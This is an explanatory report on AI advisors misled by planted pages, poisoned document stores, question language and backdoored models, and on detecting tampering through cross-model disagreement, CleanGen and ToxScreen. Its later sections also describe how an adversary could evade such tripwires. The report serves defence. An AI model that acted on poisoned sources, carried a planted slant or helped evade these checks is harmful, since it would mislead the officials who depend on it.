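An advisor first decides whether to search, then turns the official's question into one or more queries. A search engine looks these up in its index, a stored collection of pages that a crawler has gathered, and returns a list of candidate pages. Software reorders the list, discards part of it and passes the rest to the model, which writes an answer, usually with citations. The model's training affects how it words the queries and evaluates the pages, but it can only evaluate pages that the search engine returns.

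Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, expresses this as a product:

chance that an answer cites a page = chance that the page reaches the model × chance that the model then cites it

A planted page can mislead an advisor only if it reaches the model and the model accepts its claims. Using different search tools or document collections mainly affects whether the page reaches each model, and using different models mainly affects whether they accept its claims.

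When chatbots answer ordinary news questions wrongly, it is usually because they failed to find the right source. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions about that day's BBC reports. In 39% of the 1,497 wrong answers, the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant. In another 33%, it had answered from a page on the same subject with different facts. When the chatbots found the right page, they almost always gave the right answer. An adversary who controls the sources can exploit how closely models follow them.

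### Same or different models, same or different sources

Suppose the transport ministry has two advisors, and the neighbour's intelligence service has planted pages saying that the border crossing will stay open. On a subject with plenty of honest coverage, the pages might have a 30% chance of reaching a model through any one source. In a data void, a topic on which few reliable sources exist, planted pages dominate what a search finds, so the chance might be 90%. Suppose also that a model that reads the pages believes them 60% of the time. Two copies of one model react alike, while two different models react independently. The chance that both advisors mislead the ministry is then as follows:

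| The two advisors have | Well-covered subject | Data void |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same sources | 18% | 54% |
| Different models, same sources | 11% | 32% |
| Same model, different sources | 5% | 49% |
| Different models, different sources | 3% | 29% |

Separate sources help more than separate models on the well-covered subject, because planted pages have to get into both sets of sources. In the data void, separate sources make little difference because planted pages get into nearly every set. The figures are invented, and they probably understate the risk in the data void, where a model that finds no competing account is more likely to believe the planted one.

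Experiments show that different models react differently to the same pages. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, the models received ten search results, up to three of which were fabrications promoting a product or service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product, while Gemini 3 Flash recommended it in 31% of attacks.

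Attacks were more effective when several pages appeared to agree. A single page that looked authoritative succeeded 14% of the time on average. Three pages of different kinds that seemed to give independent support for the claim succeeded 25% of the time, and 73% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash. The attacker gained by adding distinct sources but not by repeating one. Agreement between sources can thus mislead models even when it confirms nothing, as it misleads officials and developers.

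Advisors that run on related models can cite very different sources. Google builds AI Overviews on a lightweight version of Gemini, but *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that AI Overviews and the Gemini chatbot shared, on average, only 11% of the sources that either listed for a question.

### One document store for every advisor

Some officials work on closed networks without web access, where their advisors may all read the same government document store or the same commercial news feed. If they do, only the first two rows of the table can apply, however many models the ministry buys.

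Chen and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG, an earlier experiment in which planting a few passages in a document collection was enough to make a model give the attacker's chosen falsehood. Getting a forged customs report into a government document store is much harder than publishing a web page, since it takes an insider, a break-in or a deceived embassy. But once the report is there, officials and models have more reason to trust it, and the advisors cannot search elsewhere for evidence that contradicts it.

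Under the earlier assumption that an adversary has a 10% chance of controlling any one advisor's answers, independent attacks would capture all three only 0.1% of the time. If the adversary can attack only through the document store and every model accepts what it retrieves, the chance of capturing all three is 10%. Using different models lowers that chance only to the extent that some of them reject the forged report.

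Closed stores can also make one source look like several. If an embassy reports by cable that the crossing will stay open, and three later reports repeat it, a search may return four documents that all rest on one conversation. A commercial feed carries the same risk when several of its articles come from one news agency. The ministry would gain more from a second collection from a different source, such as its own customs officers' daily lorry counts, than from another model that reads the first collection.

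### Two models in a data void

The monitoring group GDI ran its October 2026 test of data voids on two models that could search the web, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Share of those that presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those that flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

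By these figures, Claude presented a contested or false claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. A ministry official who reads the whole answer would often see Claude's warning, but one who skims for the main point would see the claim about equally often with either model.

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, in Ukraine. According to GDI, mainstream outlets had not reported this because it had not happened. Mistral answered "yes" and named Russia's defence ministry as its source, with no caveat. Claude also reported the ministry's statement, but added that it had found reports only from Russian state media and could not find independent confirmation. When GDI asked Mistral the question eight times, the answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact, so some of the difference between two advisors' answers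 is due to chance.

The models relied on different websites. Claude read pages from the state outlets TASS, RT and Sputnik, while GDI never saw Mistral do so. Mistral repeated the claims just as often, so it must have picked them up some other way, most likely from less prominent sites. Two advisors can therefore cite entirely different sources and still depend on one Russian press release. Citation lists can also be incomplete. Claude sometimes searched in a way that produced no citations, so GDI had to infer its sources from the text of its answers.

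Claude and Mistral models differ much more without web search. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes an Estonian benchmark that tested 60 models on 14 propaganda narratives. Claude models took the top places, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the models had to answer without searching. The tests with and without search used different model versions and scoring, but they suggest that Claude's better training affected how it presented planted claims more than whether it passed them on.

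Claude had a perfect score in Chen and colleagues' experiment but 70% in GDI's, and differences between the experiments may explain the gap. Chen and colleagues used an older version of Claude and counted only recommendations, whereas GDI also counted claims that Claude repeated with a warning. Chen and colleagues also left at least seven genuine results among the ten, so Claude could compare the planted pages with them. A ministry that tests its advisors only on well-covered subjects could wrongly conclude that they would also resist planted pages on subjects with few genuine sources, such as an obscure border crossing.

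### The language of the question

Officials who want to know about the crossing might reasonably ask in the neighbour's language, since local notices will be in it. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) shows how much the choice of language can matter. The researchers, working for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, put 54 questions about Latvia's October 2026 parliamentary election to Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google AI Overviews. They collected 18,263 answers over ten weeks and checked which ones cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced.

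| Language of the question | Cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced | Cited a source that a hostile state owned |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

For 52 of the 54 questions, answers in Russian cited such sources more often than answers in Latvian did. Asking every advisor the same question in Russian therefore steers them all towards the part of the web where the Kremlin publishes most.

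The assistants differed widely, however. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) gives the rates for questions in Russian as 57.5% for Gemini, 41.4% for Claude, 20% for Google AI Overviews and 16.8% for OpenAI. Google makes both Gemini and AI Overviews, so the design of the search system must account for much of the difference. Shortly before the election, Claude almost stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, which may reflect a change to its search or filtering. Such changes can suddenly make two advisors more or less independent without the ministry knowing.

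An answer can cite a hostile source and still be accurate. Most of the answers that the researchers could check were accurate, and some of the sources were harmless in context. Claude, for example, cited Russia's election commission on how Latvia's electoral system works. But only 5.4% of answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such. Hostile sources also appeared more often on contested subjects, with up to 80% of answers about whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers citing them.

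The problem seems specific to Russian rather than common to minority languages. In a similar study of Sweden's election, 20.9% of answers in Russian cited hostile sources, compared with 0.1% in Swedish and under 1% in Arabic and Somali.

*How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) describes a test that measured false answers instead of citations. The news outlet CivilNet asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude about seven false narratives, each in Armenian, Russian and English. For each narrative, it used neutral questions, leading questions and instructions to argue for the narrative, and it collected 504 answers in total.

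The chatbots gave false answers to 12 of the 168 neutral questions, and 11 of the 12 concerned one narrative. Fake videos in March 2026 had shown rock stars criticising Armenia's prime minister. Months later, CivilNet asked whether internationally known artists had criticised him, and the chatbots wrongly said "yes" in 11 of 24 answers. On the other six narratives, they made one mistake in 144 answers. Each chatbot answered the question about artists only six times, so at least two developers' products must have made the same mistake. A ministry that saw only the average error rate of 7% would not have known that the errors were concentrated in one narrative and shared across developers.

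The false answers may have come from web searches or from training. Some may have been guesses, since a famous artist could plausibly have criticised any given prime minister. Gemini and Claude both named specific artists, but CivilNet could not find any such criticism by those artists.

How officials phrase a question can also mislead several advisors at once. When CivilNet told the chatbots to adopt a role, such as pro-Russian analyst, 53% of the answers contained propaganda. Openly loaded questions produced propaganda in only 4% of answers, perhaps because the models recognised the false premise. Subtle mistakes did more harm in the Stanford test, where four leading models that had answered 88–96% of well-formed questions correctly scored between 19% and 70% when the question contained one small false detail. An official who has already picked up the neighbour's version of events could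 pass it to every advisor in the wording of the question.

### The dispute over "LLM grooming"

Some researchers believe that Russia deliberately fills the web with material for language models to absorb, a tactic known as LLM grooming. Their main example is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 180 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

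NewsGuard has also run wider audits of false claims in the news, not all of them Russian. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated such claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a figure of just over 28% for January 2026. Rates varied widely between chatbots. In August 2025, Claude repeated 10% of the claims and the search service Perplexity repeated nearly half, according to The Decoder.

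*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. The researchers put 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim. Nearly all of these citations were in answers to narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers attributed them to data voids, reasoning that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure ones, and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation.

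These criticisms weaken NewsGuard's figure of one third as an estimate of what ordinary users see. But Alyukov and colleagues' test was small and only in English, and almost all the Pravda citations came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot. Their argument against grooming as the explanation is also weaker than their evidence for data voids. Planted pages have the best chance of being found where nobody else has written anything, so a successful grooming campaign would also show up mainly in data voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a data void on purpose. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard report, has also explained the problem through data voids, in *AI and Data Voids* (2025). The two sides largely agree on how false claims get into answers, but disagree about how often this happens and how much of it is deliberate.

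The Latvian results fit neither account well. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations, far fewer than openly Russian sources such as Sputnik and the foreign ministry. The most cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet based in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. Hostile citations did not increase before the election, though a coordinated campaign might have increased them. They were also most common on well-documented topics, where a lack of reliable pages cannot explain them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how the assistants choose sources.

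Their study does not rule out an effect through training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's pages in Common Crawl, so they could end up in pretraining data.

The evidence that people attempt grooming is stronger than the evidence that it works. CivilNet's journalists cite leaked plans from a Russian company, the Social Design Agency, to create tens of thousands of cloned websites, partly to influence language models. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank with Israeli funding that published more than half a million words in nine days to make chatbots argue for Israel.

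The neighbour's intentions matter less to the ministry than where the errors occur. An average of 5% would be tolerable if the errors fell at random, but they are concentrated on narrow, poorly covered subjects such as the border crossing. Pages the neighbour wrote for human readers could mislead the advisors just as well as pages written for machines.

### What separate indexes, languages and source lists add

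A ministry that wants its advisors to search different indexes has few to choose from. Brave, a company that runs its own search engine, counts only three large providers: Google, Microsoft's Bing and itself. Brave has an interest in saying so, but Microsoft has closed the public service that let other companies' software search Bing. According to *How AI Assistants Search the Web*, Brave says that it supplies search results to most of the ten leading language models, and Claude is among its users. Mistral has also announced that its chatbot, Le Chat, would use Brave. A ministry that consulted Claude and Le Chat could therefore have two advisors searching the same index. Pairing either one with ChatGPT might be better, since OpenAI has its own index, according to Southern (2026) in *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows*.

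Different search products often cite different pages. Tannenbaum put 15 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity, and 96.4% of the pages they cited appeared in only one product's answers. In 85% of comparisons, two products answering the same question cited no page in common. But the questions were about commercial software, which companies publish a great many pages about. In a data void, the products have far fewer pages to choose from, and different pages can carry the same claim.

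A false story that spreads quickly can also get into several indexes at once. In October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Google and Microsoft run separate indexes, but neither could have contained much that refuted the story so soon. Separate indexes give better protection a few days later, once journalists have investigated and the indexes contain accurate pages alongside the false ones.

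Asking in a second language is cheaper than buying another model. In the Latvian study, asking in Latvian instead of Russian cut the share of answers with hostile sources from 34.6% to 4.0%, a reduction of almost nine-tenths. For questions in Russian, switching from Gemini to OpenAI's search service, which had the lowest rate, would have cut the share by about seven-tenths. The ministry should still ask in the neighbour's language, because a genuine closure notice may appear only in that language. It could ask in both and compare the sources. A second language doesn't always lead to new sources, though. In the Stanford test, English Wikipedia was among the three most-cited websites in all six regions, although five of them had questions in other languages.

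Blocking websites removes their pages from a model's search results more reliably than it removes false claims from the model's answers. GDI had Claude answer with and without a blocklist of 191 sites linked to hostile states. The blocklist cut the number of answers whose search results included those sites from 30 of 34 to one. But 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to mean anything. Presumably other sites carried the same claims. Similarly, in the Latvian data, blocking every state-owned outlet would not have touched about half of the affected Russian-language answers, because they cited only sources such as bb.lv that a hostile state influenced but did not own.

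NewsGuard reports much better results than GDI's from combining its website ratings with its database of known false claims. In *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*, the combination "completely eliminated" false claims that leading chatbots had repeated in one answer out of five. NewsGuard sells both products, and it tested them on claims already known to come from Russian influence operations. The database probably explains the better result, since it can catch a known claim on any website, but it would not help with a new lie about the border crossing.

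A list of approved sources can do more, as long as the neighbour cannot write to any of them. If one advisor reads only the ministry's lorry counts and its staff's reports from the crossing, planted web pages cannot reach it, whichever model it uses. But it would miss a closure that the neighbour had announced only online, so the ministry would also need an advisor with access to the web.

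## Disagreement between models as a sign of tampering

The clearest precedent for exposing sabotage by comparing outputs comes from compilers, which translate human-readable source code into files a computer can run. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how to tamper with a compiler so that it added a secret way in whenever it compiled Unix's login program. When the compiler compiled its own source code, it passed the tampering on to the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the tampering from the source code, so anyone who read it would find nothing wrong. He tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it.

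*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) sets out a defence that uses a second, unrelated compiler. A ministry that suspects compiler A first compiles A's source code with the unrelated compiler, T. The resulting compiler should behave exactly as A does, although its file differs from A's because T writes different machine code. The ministry then uses this new compiler to compile A's source code again. If A has not been tampered with and was built by compiling its own source code, the result will be bit-for-bit identical to A. Tampering that is missing from the source code will show up as a difference between the two files.

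The suspect compiler never runs during these two steps, so it cannot interfere with them. Compiler T only has to be free of tampering that would affect this result. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers.

When Wheeler first tried the method, on a small compiler called TinyCC, the files did not match. One cause was a bug in how TinyCC handled certain 8-bit numbers, and the other was two unused bytes that held leftover data. Once Wheeler corrected both, the files were identical. Files that haven't been tampered with have to match exactly, so any difference is worth investigating.

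Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, adds a formal proof and applies the method to four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the large industrial compiler GCC. Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs fail together, but Wheeler argues that this doesn't undermine the method. They counted accidental failures across a million inputs, whereas this test has one relevant input, the compilers' source code, and looks for an elaborate change that two teams would be unlikely to make by accident.

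That argument only partly applies to AI advisors. Two models are unlikely to independently invent the neighbour's lie about the border crossing, but both can pick it up from a shared channel.

### When honest answers differ

Language models have no equivalent of the second compilation. Two models that nobody has tampered with will still word their answers differently and sometimes reach different conclusions, so mismatches are common. The ministry has to decide how much disagreement is suspicious and set a tripwire, a rule that sends a question for human investigation when disagreement exceeds that level.

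The simplest check for tampering compares the models' final answers, which is easy when officials ask for a "yes", a "no" or a date. For longer answers, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the meaning of answers from a small set of similar-sized models. The comparison picked out confident errors, in which one model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

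Asking a single AI advisor the same question repeatedly often fails to reveal its errors. On Ding's science questions, when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, that answer was still wrong 48% of the time. An advisor with a planted belief would probably repeat it just as consistently.

Officials can also compare the advisors' reasons. *DiscoUQ* (2026) uses the content and structure of a disagreement, not only the vote count, to estimate how uncertain the group's answer is. Suppose advisor A says the crossing will stay open and advisor C says it will close. If A's answer is about this week and C's is about next month, the answers don't conflict. If C relies on a customs notice and A relies on a news site that nobody at the ministry has heard of, the disagreement deserves a closer look.

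Different citations alone are weak evidence of tampering, because search products often cite different pages for the same question. Citations are more useful for checking whether matching answers are independent. If models A and B both answer "no" and cite the same press release, the ministry has one piece of evidence instead of two.

### Measuring one model's surprise at another's answer

A third approach measures how unlikely one model finds another model's answer. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token. It can also read a finished answer and report the probability it would have given to each token. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, combine these probabilities into a score called cross-model perplexity:

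cross-model perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × sum of log p(token) )

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p(token) is the probability the second model assigns to each token, given the question and the earlier tokens in the answer. The score is 1 if every token has a probability of 1, and it rises as the probabilities fall.

In Gorbett and Jana's example, a Llama model writes that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen model gives that year a low probability. If the probability were 2% and the year were a single token, the score would be 1/0.02, or 50. If Llama wrote the correct year, 1941, and Qwen gave it a probability of 90%, the score would be 1.1.

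Gorbett and Jana tested the score by using it to separate right answers from wrong ones. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty.

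On this exam, a second model didn't have to be much more accurate than the first to be useful. One of the best results, an AUROC of 0.90, came from a Qwen model checking an OLMo model of the same size. The advantage disappeared when both models had the same knowledge gaps. In one pairing on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance.

Gorbett and Jana also compared the score with other ways of spotting wrong answers. The table covers pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points.

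| Method | MMLU | Trivia | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the second model whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Ask the first model ten times and compare meanings | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Compare the answer with the second model's own answer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Cross-model perplexity takes little compute, since the second model only has to read the answer. But a ministry that consults several models already has an answer from each, and comparing those answers worked at least as well on all three tests. Asking the second model to approve the first one's answer was barely better than guessing on two of them. The models tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may judge answers better. Even so, the ministry should put its question to each model separately before showing any of them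 another's answer.

Perplexity also works poorly on long answers, because it averages over every token. Suppose a briefing contains 200 tokens, and the second model gives 199 of them a probability of 90%. The score is 1.13 if the model gives the decisive word, "open", a probability of 2%, and 1.11 if it gives that word 90% as well. A false conclusion in an otherwise ordinary briefing would therefore barely change the score.

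### Which methods have faced real backdoors

All these results concern ordinary mistakes. By contrast, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, tested a comparison between models on real backdoors. CleanGen checks each token as the suspect model writes it:

suspicion score = probability from the suspect model / probability from a reference model

When the trigger is present, a backdoored model gives the attacker's words a much higher probability than a reference model without that backdoor does. CleanGen, a method for filtering a model's output as it is generated, uses this difference to detect tampering. It divides the probability the suspect model gives each token by the probability the reference model gives it. If the result is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and lets the reference model choose another.

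The researchers tested CleanGen on five published attacks, which made models favour a brand, give slanted opinions, insert a line of code or give harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 20–77% of the time without a defence and at most 3% of the time with CleanGen, which barely reduced the quality of the models' ordinary answers. CleanGen worked even when the reference model had a backdoor of its own, as long as a different attack had put it there.

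CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens in ordinary answers, and usually a larger share when a trigger was present. In the code attack, however, the planted line was so short that CleanGen replaced a smaller share of tokens in the sabotaged programs than in the clean ones. It still blocked the attack every time because it checked each token separately. A ministry that looked only at the average difference between two models would have missed the attack.

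Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested CleanGen on something closer to a slanted briefing. They planted hostile or favourable views of abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI in a Llama model. CleanGen brought the model's opinions closer to their original state than a method that repairs the suspect model without using a second model, and it did less damage to the model's general ability. However, it needed roughly twice the computing power.

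In this experiment, the reference was the original Llama model from before the tampering. A ministry that had such a clean model could use it instead of the suspect one. CleanGen also needs a reference model that divides text into the same tokens as the suspect model, and models from different developers often divide text differently. The easiest reference to find is therefore a closely related model, which is more likely to have been through the same poisoned training. Comparing finished answers avoids this problem because it works with any two models.

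McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, applies Thompson's warning to models that write computer code. Several models each write a program for the same task, and every program gets a score based on how surprising the other models find it:

score of a program = average, over the other models, of log(cross-model perplexity)

McDanel proposes using the program with the lowest score. McDanel explicitly assumes that the models do not all share one hidden flaw and that the tampered part is large relative to the whole program. The code attack in CleanGen plants a single line, which violates the second assumption. McDanel reports no experiments.

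| Method | What it compares | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing final answers | Each model's own answer | Ordinary errors |
| Cross-model perplexity | One model's average surprise at another's answer | Ordinary errors |
| CleanGen | Two models' probabilities for each token | Real backdoors, including political slants |
| Multi-model code validation | Several models' average surprise at a program | Nothing yet |

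So the two methods that a ministry could most easily use with commercial advisors, comparing answers and comparing reasons, have not been tested directly against deliberate tampering. They might work better against tampering than against ordinary errors, because a planted falsehood can concern an easy question that a model would get right if it had not been tampered with, but they would do worse if the falsehood reached every advisor.

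### Most alarms will be false

Suppose a ministry flags a question for possible tampering whenever its models disagree. An adversary has tampered with the answer to one question in every 1,000, and the models disagree on 80% of those questions and 20% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 questions, 100 are tampered with, and the ministry flags 80 of them. It also flags 19,980 of the 99,900 clean questions. Only 80 of the 20,060 flagged questions, or about 0.4%, were tampered with.

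In general, if r is the share of questions tampered with, d the share of those that the tripwire catches and f the share of clean questions that set it off, then

share of alarms that are real = r·d / (r·d + (1−r)·f)

A false-alarm rate of 20% is not especially pessimistic. Two advisors that each accept 10% of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.26, disagree on 13% of those claims even when no one has tampered with them. Questions about a neighbour's intentions are harder and more open to interpretation, so honest advisors will probably disagree about them more often.

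| Tripwire | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.4% |
| Catches all tampering instead of 80% | 0.5% |
| Goes off on 1% of clean questions instead of 20% | 7% |
| Used only where 1 question in 20 is tampered with | 17% |

Catching more of the tampering hardly helps, because nearly all the alarms come from clean questions. Reducing false alarms helps much more, and so does using the tripwire only on subjects that an adversary has a reason to manipulate. If the ministry asks 1,000 questions a week, the original tripwire would give its investigators 200 cases, and on average fewer than one would be real. The investigators would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

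Agreement among the advisors is only mildly reassuring. With these figures, it lowers the chance that a question has been tampered with from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,000, assuming the advisors do not share the same falsehood.

Gorbett and colleagues devised a check that can expose some errors even when two models agree. They ask both models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is false. In the worst case in their experiments, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and the check alone proved that at least 11% were false.

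The check cannot detect when both models consistently accept a falsehood and reject the truth. If both have learned that the neighbour always bluffs, they will say that the crossing will stay open and deny that it will close. Contradictions are a sign of confusion, so a successful deception campaign may produce none.

### Making alarms more informative

A ministry can reduce false alarms by recording how often its advisors normally disagree on each subject. If they disagree on 2% of questions about tariffs and 30% of questions about a neighbouring country's politics, a single threshold for both would send investigators many false alarms about politics and might miss a serious change on tariffs.

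Officials can also count disagreements across many questions. Suppose they ask 20 different questions about the border each week, and the advisors usually disagree on four of them, or 20%. If tampering affects the whole subject and raises the rate to 80%, the advisors will disagree on about 16. An alarm set at 12 disagreements would catch 99% of such campaigns and go off in one out of 10,000 weeks without tampering. If the adversary tampers with the subject in one week out of 1,000, about 90% of the alarms would be real, even though disagreement on any single question is still as unreliable a sign of tampering as before.

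Real results would be worse, because this calculation treats the 20 disagreements as unrelated. One ambiguous speech by the neighbour's president could make untampered models disagree on a dozen questions. Pooling also fails if the adversary tampers with a single fact, or if a backdoor responds only to the name of the crossing, which most of the questions leave out.

Asking the same questions every week shows officials when each advisor's answer changes. A genuine announcement should eventually change every advisor's answer, whereas tampering with one model or one search index changes only some of them. If A switches from "it will close" to "it will stay open" while B and C do not change, officials should find out what changed for A. The cause may be innocent, such as A finding the news first or its developer releasing a new version, so the ministry needs to log model versions and search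 settings along with the answers. Officials should also ask each question several times each week to learn how much an advisor's answers vary by chance.

A record of past answers is less useful against poisoned pretraining data. If the model's answers were already slanted when the ministry began recording them, the slant is part of the baseline and will never appear as a shift.

The direction of the disagreements can reveal a slant even when it has no clear starting date. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes make a neighbouring country look more threatening than it is and sometimes less. If one model dissents on ten unrelated questions about that country, and its mistakes are equally likely to go either way, the chance that all ten favour the country is 1 in 1,024. A model can also lean one way without tampering, so the fairest comparison is with its dissents about other countries.

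Investigators can then start with the simplest checks. They can telephone the border crossing, read the pages behind the unusual answer, see when they appeared and who published them, and ask the advisor again without those pages. If the answer changes back, the cause is probably in the sources. If it doesn't, the cause may be the model, its instructions or its stored documents. McDanel warns that people may dismiss malicious code as a hallucination (something the model invented on its own) or as poor programming, and a false sentence in a briefing is just as easy to excuse. Investigators should keep a record of errors that look innocent, because several about the same border crossing would be stronger evidence of tampering than any one alone.

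An alarm does not show which advisor is at fault. If planted pages have misled A and B, the lone dissenter is the one that was not manipulated. Until officials know which advisor is at fault, how they should treat the answer depends on their rule for combining the advisors. A careful adversary will also try to prevent the advisors from disagreeing.

### Inspecting one model for poison

The alternative is to examine each model separately. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, to test how well this works. The defender in these tests has the model's parameters and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but does not have the training data, a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of the trigger.

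The most successful method was a brute-force search, which needs only the model's answers. The researchers inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 test questions and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the researchers always included the trigger among the candidates. A real defender would have to guess it, and a trigger several words long might never come up. Methods that tried to construct the trigger from scratch never found it, and instead produced strings that made the model misbehave regardless of the backdoor.

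Some backdoors have no trigger word. Hughes and colleagues trained models to speak badly of one famous person whenever he came up, however the prompt referred to him. They note that searching through tokens cannot reveal this backdoor unless the defender already suspects who the target is. A model that plays down a neighbouring country's threats whenever someone mentions the border would be equally hard to find.

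Other results are more encouraging for a defender. A backdoor tied to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, so tests on related subjects may expose a backdoor whose exact target is unknown. Models with backdoors that slanted their opinions also scored up to 10 percentage points differently from their clean twins on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, though their average ability hardly changed. A ministry without a clean twin could compare each new version's score with the previous version's, though an ordinary update might also change the score.

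Other single-model methods don't need the parameters either. *ConfGuard* (2025) looks for passages that a model writes with unusually high and steady confidence, and reports near-perfect detection of five kinds of attack. The method relies on the model reproducing a set sequence of words, so it would probably miss a slant that is worded differently each time. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly feeds a model its own output, on the theory that a backdoored model will drift towards the patterns its attacker planted.

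Unlike comparing advisors, inspection can find a backdoor even if every model has it. But it is hard to do on a commercial advisor. The ToxScreen search would take about 3.6 million questions for each kind of bad behaviour. It also turns up tokens that make a model misbehave but are not the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues ruled out most of these by analysing the parameters, which the developers of the leading commercial models do not release. For that step, a ministry would have to rely on the developer or on an auditor with access. Inspection also cannot detect false web pages or a forged customs report, because the model that reads them may have no backdoor. Comparing answers can reveal both, provided at least one advisor has not read the false source.

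## How an adversary can keep the models in agreement

A tripwire goes off only when the advisors disagree, so an adversary who expects one will try either to keep the advisors' answers close together or to make disagreement so common that nobody looks into it.

### Changing every answer at once

The most direct way is to tamper with something that all the advisors depend on, such as a labelling vendor or the web pages that their search tools find. If all three of the ministry's advisors then predict that the border crossing will stay open, the tripwire won't go off, however well officials have tuned it. The best protection is an advisor that doesn't depend on the shared source. If the ministry has none, officials can still check the answers for signs of a shared error.

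Gorbett and colleagues' consistency check, which involves asking models about both a claim and its opposite, finds some of these errors. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and both accept the false statement in 10 pairs. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true statement, so the check detects a contradiction. In the other 4, both reject the true statement, so their answers are as consistent as correct ones and the check misses the error.

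In the experiments, the check exposed between 71% and 98% of the errors that two models shared in their yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset. Much of this success came from the models' tendency to answer "yes" to almost everything. After the researchers corrected for this tendency, the check exposed between 30% and 78%. They also proved that no analysis of the same answers can expose more without assuming something about which statements are true.

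The ministry would have to write its pairs carefully. "The crossing will stay open all week" and "the crossing will close at some point this week" are exact opposites. But a crossing can stay open to cars and close to lorries, so a model could accept both of those statements without making a mistake.

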